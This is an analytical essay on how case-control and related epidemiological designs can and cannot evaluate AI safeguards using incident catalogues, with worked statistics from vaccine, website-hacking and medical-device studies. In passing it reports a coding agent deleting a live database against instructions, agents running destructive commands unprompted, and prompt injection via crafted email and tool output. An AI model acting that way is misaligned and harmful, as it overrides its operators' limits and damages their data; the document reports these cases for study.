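Comparing incidents with uneventful deployments measures the whole effect of a practice, both in preventing hazards and in stopping them before they do damage. This is usually what a company wants to know before it adopts a safeguard. The main difficulty is that teams that adopt a safeguard also tend to differ from other teams in many ways.

In *The validity of test-negative design for assessment of typhoid conjugate vaccine protection*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a similar difference matters. They used data from a trial in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that randomly assigned 150 areas to a typhoid vaccine or a Japanese encephalitis vaccine. Comparing the children who received the two vaccines, they found that the typhoid vaccine prevented 89% of typhoid cases. They then analysed the data as though the vaccines had not been randomised, comparing children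 who took the typhoid vaccine with children in the same areas who didn't, and the estimate fell to 79%. When they simulated 1,000 ordinary matched case-control studies, the median estimate was 70%.

One possible explanation is that families who accept vaccines are also more likely to take a feverish child to a clinic, so doctors detect more of their typhoid. The areas with the Japanese encephalitis vaccine allowed a check, because that vaccine has no known effect on typhoid. Vaccinated children there appeared to have about twice the typhoid rate of unvaccinated children.

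Companies that require human approval may also read their logs more carefully and find more incidents, which would make approval look less useful than it is. Reviewers can check for this kind of bias by calculating an odds ratio for a practice that couldn't plausibly affect harm, such as how a team formats its code comments. If the result is far from 1, the groups probably differ in some way that also distorts the result for approval.

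### The same system at an earlier time

A system can also serve as its own comparison. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced this *case-crossover design* in 1991 to study what triggers sudden events such as heart attacks. The researcher compares what a patient was doing shortly before the attack with how much of the time that patient normally does it. Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. II. Types of Controls*, note that fixed differences between people can't confound the result and that the researcher only needs to study people who had the event. Both advantages would help someone who has only the logs of systems that failed.

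Suppose 20 systems each had one incident, and staff had switched off human approval in each system for 5% of its running time. If approval made no difference, about one of the 20 incidents should fall in those periods. If six did, the incident rate was about eight times as high with approval off, because six incidents fell in 5% of the time and 14 in the other 95%.

The design works only for conditions that change over time within a system, so it can't evaluate a safeguard that a system always had or never had. It also doesn't remove differences between moments, as it does differences between systems. If staff switch off approval when they are busy, the rush itself may have caused the incidents. Software also changes in ways that patients don't. If the developer replaced the underlying model the week before the incident, the earlier period may be a poor guide to how the later system would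 have behaved with approval on.

### False alarms

Comparing false alarms with real hazards is the natural way to find out which features of an alert indicate a real hazard. This helps people decide which alerts to read first. Under some conditions, the comparison can also test whether a practice prevents hazards.

Vaccine researchers do something similar in the *test-negative design*. They enrol people who come to a clinic with the same symptoms and test them all for the disease. Those who test positive are the cases, and the rest are the comparison group. Since everyone in the study went to the clinic, the two groups are probably similar in how readily they seek care.

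In the areas of Dhaka that had the typhoid vaccine, 67 blood samples from children tested positive for typhoid. Of these, 22 came from vaccinated children and 45 from unvaccinated ones. Another 2,294 samples grew no bacteria, 1,838 from vaccinated children and 456 from unvaccinated ones. The odds ratio is (22/45) ÷ (1,838/456), or about 0.12, which means the vaccine prevented about 88% of cases. Feng and colleagues got the same figure after adjusting for age, hygiene and other factors, and it nearly matches the 89% from the randomised comparison.

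An AI reviewer could take all the alerts from one monitoring system, sort them into real hazards and false alarms, and compare how often the practice was present in each group. The cases in both groups would have come to light in the same way, and their logs would probably be about equally complete.

But according to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, the method assumes that the vaccine has no effect on the other causes of the same symptoms. This assumption is safer for vaccines than for software. A typhoid vaccine doesn't prevent influenza, but a safeguard for AI agents could easily affect both real hazards and false alarms. For instance, blocking internet access might cut real hazards from 100 to 50 and false alarms from 400 to 200, since an agent that can't get online produces less strange network traffic, harmful or harmless. The odds ratio would be 1, so the block would seem to have no effect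 even though it halved the real hazards. If a different safeguard also halved the real hazards but doubled the false alarms by setting off needless warnings, it would seem to cut the hazards by three quarters.

People may also change a practice because of the false alarms. A team that gets many false alarms might switch off the approval step that keeps interrupting it. Approval would then be unusually rare among the comparison cases, and would look as though it caused real hazards. A similar bias affected a well-known study that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The comparison patients had other digestive disorders, and some had given up coffee because of them. They therefore drank less coffee than the population the cancer patients came from, which made coffee look worse than it should have.

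The reviewer also can't learn anything this way about hazards that never set off an alert. The vaccine design has a similar limit. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* notes that the design's usual form can show whether a vaccine prevents symptomatic infections, but not whether it prevents infection.

### Near-misses

Near-misses are appealing comparison cases because they closely resemble incidents. They show what stops a hazard from becoming harm. For example, a reviewer could collect attempts to slip malicious code into public projects, like the one in AISI's test, and ask what the maintainers who refused the code did differently from those who accepted it.

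Near-misses mislead a reviewer who uses them to judge a practice that acts earlier, by preventing the hazard. The first row of the table below describes 10,000 deployments with none of the practices, and each other row describes 10,000 similar deployments with one of them. The odds ratios here are for *having* the practice, so a figure below 1 means less harm.

| | Hazards | Harms | Near-misses | Uneventful | Odds ratio against uneventful deployments | Odds ratio against near-misses |
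| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No practice | 200 | 40 | 160 | 9,800 | | |
| Halves all hazards | 100 | 20 | 80 | 9,900 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Removes mainly mild hazards | 100 | 30 | 70 | 9,900 | 0.74 | 1.7 |
| Stops half of the harms once a hazard exists | 200 | 20 | 180 | 9,800 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The practice that halves all hazards prevents 20 of 40 harms. But a fifth of hazards cause harm with or without it, so it reduces harms and near-misses in the same proportion. A reviewer who compares only these two groups gets (20/40) ÷ (80/160) = 1 and concludes that the practice does nothing.

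The next practice also removes 100 hazards, but most of them are mild ones that would not have caused harm. Harms fall from 40 to 30 and near-misses from 160 to 70. With near-misses as the comparison group, the odds ratio is (30/40) ÷ (70/160), or about 1.7, so the practice looks harmful even though it prevented a quarter of the harms. With ten times as many deployments, the reviewer would get the same wrong answer with more confidence.

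Only for the practice in the last row do near-misses give roughly the right answer, because it acts after the hazard has appeared. An emergency stop might work like this. (The figure is 0.44 rather than 0.5 because harm is not rare among hazards.)

Writing down the steps that lead to harm helps researchers choose a comparison group. Abbara, Guillemot and colleagues (2022) recommend this for studies of antibiotic resistance in *From Pathophysiological Hypotheses to Case–Control Study Design*. A person may start without a bacterium, pick up an ordinary strain, then carry a resistant one, and finally fall ill. Antibiotics might affect any of these steps, and each step needs its own comparison group. A doctor choosing a drug for an infected patient wants to know what distinguishes resistant infections from ordinary ones, which requires a comparison with patients who have ordinary infections.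 Studying how antibiotics affect the whole path from healthy to infected requires uninfected people as well. Only one of the 47 studies that Abbara and colleagues reviewed used both kinds of comparison group.

A reviewer of AI incidents who can get data on both near-misses and uneventful deployments should compare harms and near-misses separately with the same uneventful deployments. For the practice that removes mainly mild hazards, this gives 0.74 for harms and 0.43 for near-misses. Both fell, and near-misses fell further. The misleading 1.7 is 0.74 divided by 0.43.

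Wacholder and colleagues are wary of using several comparison groups just because the researcher can't decide between them. If the results disagree, the researcher has to choose one group's results and in effect discard the rest. They see more value in a second group when it has its own purpose, as near-misses do here.

### Berkson's bias

The error with near-misses is an example of Berkson's bias, which also produced the false link between weak passwords and poor filtering in the previous section. When two things both affect whether a case gets into the sample, they will usually be related within the sample, even if they are unrelated in the whole population.

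Here the sample consists of deployments that had a hazard, and the two things are the practice and the severity of whatever might go wrong. The figures for the mild-hazard practice could have arisen this way. Without the practice, there are 50 severe hazards, half of which cause harm, and 150 mild ones, a tenth of which cause harm, for a total of 25 + 15 = 40 harms. The practice has no effect on severe hazards but cuts the mild ones from 150 to 50, leaving 25 + 5 = 30 harms.

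Severe hazards occur in 50 of every 10,000 deployments, with or without the practice. But among deployments that had a hazard, the hazard was severe in half of those with the practice and only a quarter of those without it. The practice seems to be associated with severe hazards because it has removed most of the mild ones.

An analyst might try to correct for this by comparing only hazards of the same severity. Half of the severe hazards and a tenth of the mild ones do harm whether or not the practice is used, so the odds ratio would be 1 in both groups. This would correctly show that the practice doesn't stop hazards from becoming harm. But it would miss the ten harms that the practice prevented, because the sample excludes the deployments in which the practice prevented a hazard.

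Berkson's bias can also make a useless practice look good. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who took tests were mostly either seriously ill or health workers, who tested often because of their jobs. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that working in health care seemed to protect people from severe COVID in those data because the sample included many health workers with mild infections but few other people with mild infections.

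Close monitoring of AI agents could look protective for the same reason. Imagine two teams that each have 10 harms and 40 near-misses. One monitors its agents closely and records all 40 near-misses, while the other notices only 10. The first team's records then contain four near-misses per harm, and the second team's contain one. The odds ratio for monitoring is 0.25, so monitoring seems to have cut the odds of harm by three quarters, although it prevented no harms.

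## What incident catalogues show without comparison cases

Public catalogues of AI incidents hold thousands of entries but almost no uneventful deployments. The entries aren't a random sample of harms either, because most of them come from journalists' reports.

### Where the entries come from

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it and 5,866 submissions, 84% of which came from 123 named people. Most contributors send in an article they have read about an incident, though some also run keyword searches. Editors then decide whether the incident qualifies, partly by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

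The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. Its language models sort events from Event Registry, a news platform that, according to the OECD, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are duplicates, because the system links articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit months later may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in 2024 and 2025, they found 85 entries, of which four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

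The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works much like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit reports, mainly from news and trade media, and editors review them. Its scope is wider because it also accepts controversies.

*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on its own search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and academic demonstrations. The search found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. Only 184 of these involve harm to a real party. Most of the others are weaknesses found or demonstrated before anyone was hurt. The paper acknowledges a conflict of interest, because its compilers' employer sells security products for AI agents.

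Companies contribute little to the public record of their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three general catalogues into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported the incident itself in only 33 cases. They may have said more elsewhere, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers had received one.

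### What an event has to get through

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a catalogue. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language.

- **Detection.** Someone has to notice the harm. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, which may look quite ordinary.
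- **Attribution.** Someone has to realise that an AI system was responsible, and not a clerk or a general lending rule.
- **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. The bank may replace the model before anyone examines it.
- **Disclosure.** Whoever has the record must tell a journalist, a regulator or a court. The bank has little reason to, and no single applicant may be able to afford a lawsuit.
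- **Capture.** The catalogue has to pick up the report, which is less likely if it appeared only in a local newspaper.
- **Scope.** The report has to fit the catalogue's definition. Editors of the AI Incident Database would usually turn down a statistical disparity with no identifiable events behind it.

The probabilities of passing these filters multiply. Suppose a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each one, and the credit-scoring harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of such crashes would reach the catalogue, but fewer than 2% of the credit-scoring harms would. An analyst who treated the catalogue's counts as true frequencies would overestimate the ratio of crashes to unfair credit scores by a factor of 34.

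Incident catalogues are most likely to omit harms that are slow, diffuse and hard to trace to a system, especially in poor or remote communities. They are somewhat more likely to include bias cases that reach the courts, and most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms with an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk.

Company filings wouldn't fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. In one case where the company had not disclosed that type of risk, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

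The last filter can also remove the cases that a reviewer most needs. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether law firms should check every citation in a document that an AI system drafted. Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, a made-up citation counts as an incident once a lawyer files it with a court, but normally not if someone catches it in a private draft. The database can therefore supply plenty of firms where checking failed or never happened, but almost none where it worked. The rule is sensible because the editors want a record of events that had consequences. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that by late 2022 the editors already had a backlog of submissions that didn't meet their definition of an incident.

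### Autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is unusual because it includes many cases without harm, so it seems to offer a comparison. Its compilers focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They sort these by how independently the system acted during the event, not by how it was marketed. Harm occurred in 8% of records for assistants, 8% for systems that needed a person's approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

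The registry's compilers reject the inference that human approval prevents harm, because the records came to light in different ways. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 92 of the 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in real use, and in 87 of the 92 records of failures without an attacker. It occurred in only 2 of the 199 weaknesses made public through responsible disclosure, which usually means that a researcher told the company privately first, and in 3 of the 86 research demonstrations.

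Two cases from 2025 illustrate the difference. In June, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. In July, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live production database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The registry classes Copilot as an assistant and the Replit agent as semi-autonomous. The counts for the 336 records show that much of the pattern comes from cases like these.

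| | Assistants | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm among attacks and failures in use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Harm among disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| Harm among all records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Share of records that came from use | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

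The last two rows are nearly the same. At every level of autonomy, attacks and failures in use nearly always involved harm, and researchers' findings almost never did. The share of harmful records therefore depends mostly on the share that came from researchers. If researchers published another 76 harmless findings about assistants, the figure for assistants would fall from 8% to about 4%, although assistants would be no safer.

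The compilers also reweighted the records so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes as the full registry. The shares became 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so the steep rise disappeared. But the figure for approval-gated systems depends on disclosure routes with only one or two records at that level.

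This adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous systems do more damage, they will produce more harmful events in use, and a larger share of their records will come from use. Holding the disclosure route fixed would then hide part of the effect, because the route would itself partly result from autonomy. To find out, a researcher would need the number of deployments or runs at each level of autonomy, which the registry doesn't include.

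One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved harm. Leaving that site out raises the share of harmful records from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry is even less informative about particular safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed. So a reviewer couldn't reliably count the harmful events that had a given practice in place, let alone compare them with harmless ones.

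### A check against mandatory crash reports

People also use catalogues to judge whether a risk is growing. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

More entries in a catalogue can mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two for conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that conversations where the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because the researchers extended OpenAI's data to every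 chatbot and applied its results on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about self-harm, which probably makes the totals too high. Still, they show that total harm can grow while each use becomes safer.

Driverless cars allow a better check, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to test what an analyst could infer from the AI Incident Database alone. They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic surveillance, where health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts. The six phases run from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare and under control. They used a set of rules to assign each month to a phase, based on how high the count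 is and whether it is rising.

They collected 75 incidents from the database and applied the same rules to both records for the 85 months in which they overlapped. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

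The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then looked for shifts in the level of each series and found five in the state's record and three in the database. Two of these coincided. The shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 appeared only in the state's record.

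The test somewhat disadvantaged the database, which had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The state's record always had some, so the phases couldn't agree in those months. They matched in 13 of the other 39. The two records also cover different events. The database series included Tesla crashes, in which a human driver was supposed to be supervising, while the state's record covers companies' tests on Californian roads and includes bumps too minor for newspapers to report. Some of the disagreement must come from these differences, but an analyst with only the database could not have measured them.

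Mileage also affects how incident counts are interpreted. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed about level while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so these data don't establish that the cars became safer.

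The researchers had more success when they read the reports themselves. They left out Tesla and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents would mostly rise and fall with miles driven. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, its competitor Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. The last two dates are about six months and two months after the nearest shifts in the state's record. This result is encouraging, but the researchers did the reading themselves instead of using an outside panel unaware of the answer. They also acknowledge that their assumption let them detect changes in how widely companies deployed the cars, but not in how dangerous the cars were.

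### Does harm depend on capability?

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about risk from a catalogue even when they know its limits. Hoffmann (2025) wrote in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that to date "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities." She had studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database to identify how AI systems cause harm, then checked her categories against a random sample of 200.

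Many of her cases involve simple systems with a single purpose. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, and errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy affected more than 19% of these people. Nobody corrected the errors until a lawsuit forced an inspection. In Britain, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed more than half of the flagged recordings as invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.

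These cases establish, without a comparison group, that a system doesn't need to be powerful to do serious harm. Policies that cover only models trained with large amounts of computing power would miss them. Elsewhere in the report, Hoffmann makes the more careful claim that a system's propensity to harm "is not always tied to its capabilities", which her evidence supports well.

A weak correlation between capability and harm is a different claim. To test it, she would need to rate systems by capability and know how often each kind caused harm per use, which requires data on the uses that went well. Suppose simple systems caused 150 of 200 incidents and advanced ones caused 50. If simple systems accounted for 95% of all use, the advanced ones would have caused about six times as many incidents per use. If each accounted for half, the advanced ones would have caused a third as many. A fair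 comparison would also match systems on similar tasks, since a company may give its most capable system the most dangerous work.

Hoffmann warns that the database doesn't reflect how common different harms are. Her statement that context and governance are a "stronger determinant" of risk can't be supported without data on how common those harms are. Many people who want to regulate by computing power worry about rare catastrophes from future models, which a record of past incidents can't rule out.

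### Better uses for a catalogue

Catalogues are better at showing what can go wrong. The Agent Incident Registry has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands or published material without instructions. A developer who had thought only about hackers would learn from these records that an agent can do damage unprompted.

Catalogues can also show what a test leaves out. The registry's compilers compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combine 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks. The tests correspond to three of the registry's twelve types of system. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns, so none covers a failure without an attacker. An agent that passed them all could still delete a database on its own, as the Replit agent reportedly did. To test for that, developers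 would have to vary the agent's workload and permissions without adding malicious text.

The compilers are also using their records as starting points for new attack scenarios. They caution against using the number of records to decide which tests to run first. A type of failure with two records may be rare, or companies may keep quiet about it.

Catalogues are less useful to engineers who want to know exactly how a failure happened. Richards and colleagues note that press reports generally lack the technical detail needed for this. The first death of a pedestrian in a crash with an autonomous vehicle is an exception. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk in that case with the help of regulators' published investigations, which most entries don't have.

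Richards and colleagues used 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database to study how companies and governments respond after a failure. A catalogue does contain comparison cases for this question, because some incidents received a response and others didn't. They found that many incidents involving large, easily identified technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown makers seemed to provoke the most demand for new laws. Selection can still distort this comparison, because a company's apology or a new bill is itself news, and some incidents may be in the database only because someone responded to them.

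## Deployed systems studied with a comparison group

An analyst who has only a catalogue of incidents must guess how common a practice is among systems that caused no trouble. Researchers have better data for websites, medical devices and driverless cars, because somebody keeps a list of the whole population or counts the miles driven. They have compared hacked websites with a random sample of sites, recalled medical devices with other devices on the market, and driverless cars with human drivers.

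### Hacked websites

The precedent comes from computer security and involves no AI. *Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise* (Vasek and Moore, 2014) used a case-control study to find out why hackers get into some web servers and not others. It looked especially at content management systems such as WordPress and Joomla, which let people run a website without writing code. Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore published an extended study in 2016.

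They had two groups of hacked sites. The first was 29,682 domains that hosted phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another brand to steal people's details. Anti-phishing organisations and companies had reported these domains between November 2012 and January 2013. The second was about 11,000 domains used in search-redirection attacks, in which a hacker alters a legitimate site to send visitors from search engines to an illicit pharmacy. Moore and two other researchers had found these by running 218 drug-related searches over 14 months.

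For comparison, the team drew a random sample of 210,496 domains from the register of all .com addresses. They then downloaded each site's front page and searched its code for traces of a content management system, its version and its plugins (optional add-ons) (Wadleigh, 2015, *Tracking How Cybercriminals Compromise Websites to Sell Counterfeit Goods*). *A scientific approach to fighting web-based cybercrime* (Moore, 2016) gives these odds ratios for sites with each system, relative to sites with none.

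| System | Search redirection | Phishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joomla | 23.82 | 7.05 |
| WordPress | 17.08 | 4.41 |
| Drupal | 6.56 | 0.78 |
| TYPO3 | 4.20 | 0.14 |
| Zen Cart | 2.35 | 4.80 |
| Blogger | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Homestead | 0.16 | 0.04 |

WordPress sites with at least one of the 50 most popular plugins also had 22% higher odds of compromise than other WordPress sites, and the odds were 54% higher in the same comparison for Joomla. WordPress sites with ten or more of the 50 had about twice the odds of sites with none. Wadleigh also tested each add-on separately, 50 for each system. About five of those 100 tests should look significant by chance, but 38 did, and 32 of the 38 linked the add-on to higher odds of compromise. The largest odds ratio was 26, for a plugin called MM Forms Community, but its 95% interval runs from 5 to 634.

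More plugins give a hacker more code to attack. But people who install many plugins may also run busier sites, which are worth more to a hacker, and the study can't separate these explanations.

The figures for search redirection probably exaggerate the danger of WordPress and Joomla. A hacked site was counted only if it came up in a search for drugs. Many .com domains are parked or almost unvisited and wouldn't have come up even if someone had hacked them, so they don't belong in the comparison group. They are also less likely to run WordPress, so including them makes WordPress look riskier.

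Wadleigh later made a comparison that avoids much of this problem. Among sites that Google returned in searches for luxury brands, he compared those that redirected shoppers to counterfeit stores with those that didn't. The odds of redirecting were about 1.6 times as high for sites built with a content management system as for sites built without one. This figure concerns a different trade and combines all the systems, so it doesn't directly correct the figure of 17 for WordPress. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of comparison group mattered a great deal.

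### Why current software looked worse

Security experts generally advise people to update their software, because updates repair known flaws. Vasek and Moore found that sites with outdated versions of WordPress were *less* likely to be among the hacked ones. Wadleigh found much the same for plugins. He could identify the version of 19 popular WordPress plugins, and for 14 of them the share of hacked sites was higher among those with the current version. For the contact-form plugin Contact Form 7, the shares were 34% with the current version and 24% with an older one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.58. (The percentages aren't real-world risks, since the researchers had added tens of thousands of hacked sites to a random sample.)

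A split of 14 to 5 isn't overwhelming, since it would arise by chance about once in 16 times if the plugins were independent. But every statistically significant difference went in the same direction, and so did the result for WordPress itself.

Wadleigh's explanation is that hackers concentrate on current versions because they have more users. Suppose hackers attack 20% of the sites running the current version and 5% of those running old ones, and that attacks succeed 20% of the time against current sites and 40% of the time against old ones. Hackers will then break into 4% of the current sites and 2% of the old ones. Updated sites have twice the break-in rate even though updating halves the chance that an attack succeeds.

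To find out whether updating works, a reviewer would have to compare sites that hackers attack equally often. Vasek came closer by following sites after a break-in. The talk *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014) reported that fewer than 5% of owners of hacked WordPress sites later updated them, but that hackers got back into the updated sites only about half as often as into the rest. Hackers had already found every site in this group, so they may have tried the updated and outdated ones about equally often. In the invented example, that would leave the difference between one in five and two in five.

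This second result fits the usual advice, but it is also inconclusive. Owners who update after a break-in may also change their passwords or delete files the hacker left behind, and either step could account for some of the benefit.

Late updates are unlikely to explain the first result. The researchers may have checked the software version on some sites after the break-in, so an owner who had updated in response would count as having current software. But too few owners did this to account for much of the pattern.

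Attackers may behave the same way towards AI agents. If they study whichever agent most companies use, a popular and well-defended agent could have more incidents per deployment than an obscure one with poor defences. A reviewer could reduce this bias by matching agents by how widely companies use them, or by recording failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### Recalls of medical devices

In the United States, nearly all AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require a company to test the device prospectively on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies more often recall devices that lack clinical validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has cleared, so the researchers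 could study all 950. They searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. The other 890 served as the comparison group.

Companies had reported no clinical validation for some devices, tests on existing data for others, and prospective trials for the rest. The odds ratio for recall was 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported validation and 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for devices from publicly traded companies. Both ratios are adjusted for the other factor, as well as for medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

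A recall isn't an incident in the sense used here. Companies recall products to correct or remove a fault, which may not have hurt anyone. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributes only 26 of the recalls to physical or patient-related harms. One company recalled its device for low battery life.

The US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues.

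#### Company type and time on the market

Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The 92% makes the difference look too large because Lee and colleagues counted every recall, and the 60 recalled devices averaged three each. The odds ratio is a better measure because each device counts only once, and it is still large, at 5.9.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon, but other explanations are plausible. A recall requires someone to notice a fault and a company to act on it. Public companies may sell many more units of each device, which gives users more chances to find faults, and they may have more staff looking for them. Public companies made nearly 99% of recalled units. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many units of every device were in use, including devices that nobody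 recalled.

Time on the market could also distort the results. The main analysis recorded only whether a company had ever recalled a device, and it put all clearances from 2020 to 2024 in one category. A device cleared in early 2020 could have been recalled at any point over almost five years, while one cleared in 2024 had less than a year. If the older devices in that category more often lacked validation, devices without validation would have had more recalls even if validation made no difference. If the newer ones lacked it more often, the true association would be stronger than the reported one.

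#### The 2026 follow-up

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) modelled how long each of 903 devices stayed on the market before a recall. The devices were authorised up to August 2024, and companies had recalled 43 of them. Devices with clinical evidence again had a lower unadjusted recall rate.

| | Devices | Recalled |
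| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The first two rows give an odds ratio of about 3.2, close to the 2.8 from Lee and colleagues. But the difference shrank greatly once the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicts a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if the company did no clinical study, and 3.7% if it did one. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so these data are compatible with no effect.

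Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information is associated with more recalls. They had decided in advance to count an association as evidence if their model gave at least an 80% probability for its direction, which is a much lower threshold than usual. However, because they had more than 30 factors and only 43 recalled devices, they used a statistical method designed to pull weak effects towards zero. The true effect could therefore be larger than their estimate.

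Hardware was the strongest factor in the model. Devices that combine software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Their motors, batteries and locks can fail even when the AI works well. If these devices also lack a clinical study more often, hardware could produce much of the unadjusted difference.

In principle, differences in hardware could account for the whole gap in recall rates. Suppose studies had no effect, and hardware were present in 5% of the devices with a study, 57% of those without one, and 51% of those with missing information. The three recall rates would then be 2.6%, 7.8% and 7.2%, as in the table. The real split is unlikely to be so extreme, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference. A future study could easily check this by limiting the comparison to software.

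#### Scrutiny

Companies are much more likely to recall a device if someone has already reported a problem with it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found recalls for 14 of 36 devices with adverse-event reports (39%) and for 26 of 655 without (4%). Ren and colleagues used an FDA database of adverse events and a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both, but only 2.7% of the 826 that appeared in neither.

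The devices with reports may have had more faults, more users, or users who were more willing to complain. Manufacturers issue the European notices themselves when they take corrective action. A company that issues one for a fault in Europe will often have to recall the same device in the United States, so we can't learn much from the notice about what caused the recall.

Ren and colleagues adjusted for these reports when they estimated the effect of clinical studies, and this may have hidden part of the effect. An untested device may give wrong readings that lead doctors to complain, so adjusting for complaints, like matching on a consequence of the practice, removes one route by which testing could prevent recalls. An analysis that adjusted for hardware and specialty but not for complaints would be more informative.

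The meaning of "validated" also varies between studies. Ren and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 56% of devices. Using a stricter standard, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere could link only 2.5% of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay (2026). With so few trials, almost every recalled device would lack one even if trials had no effect on recalls.

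Lee and colleagues recommend requiring prospective evaluation, or letting a clearance lapse if the company doesn't supply confirming data. There are good reasons to test a medical device on patients regardless of the recall figures, such as finding out whether it helps them. But the two studies don't establish how many recalls such a rule would prevent.

### Driverless cars: comparing crashes with crashes

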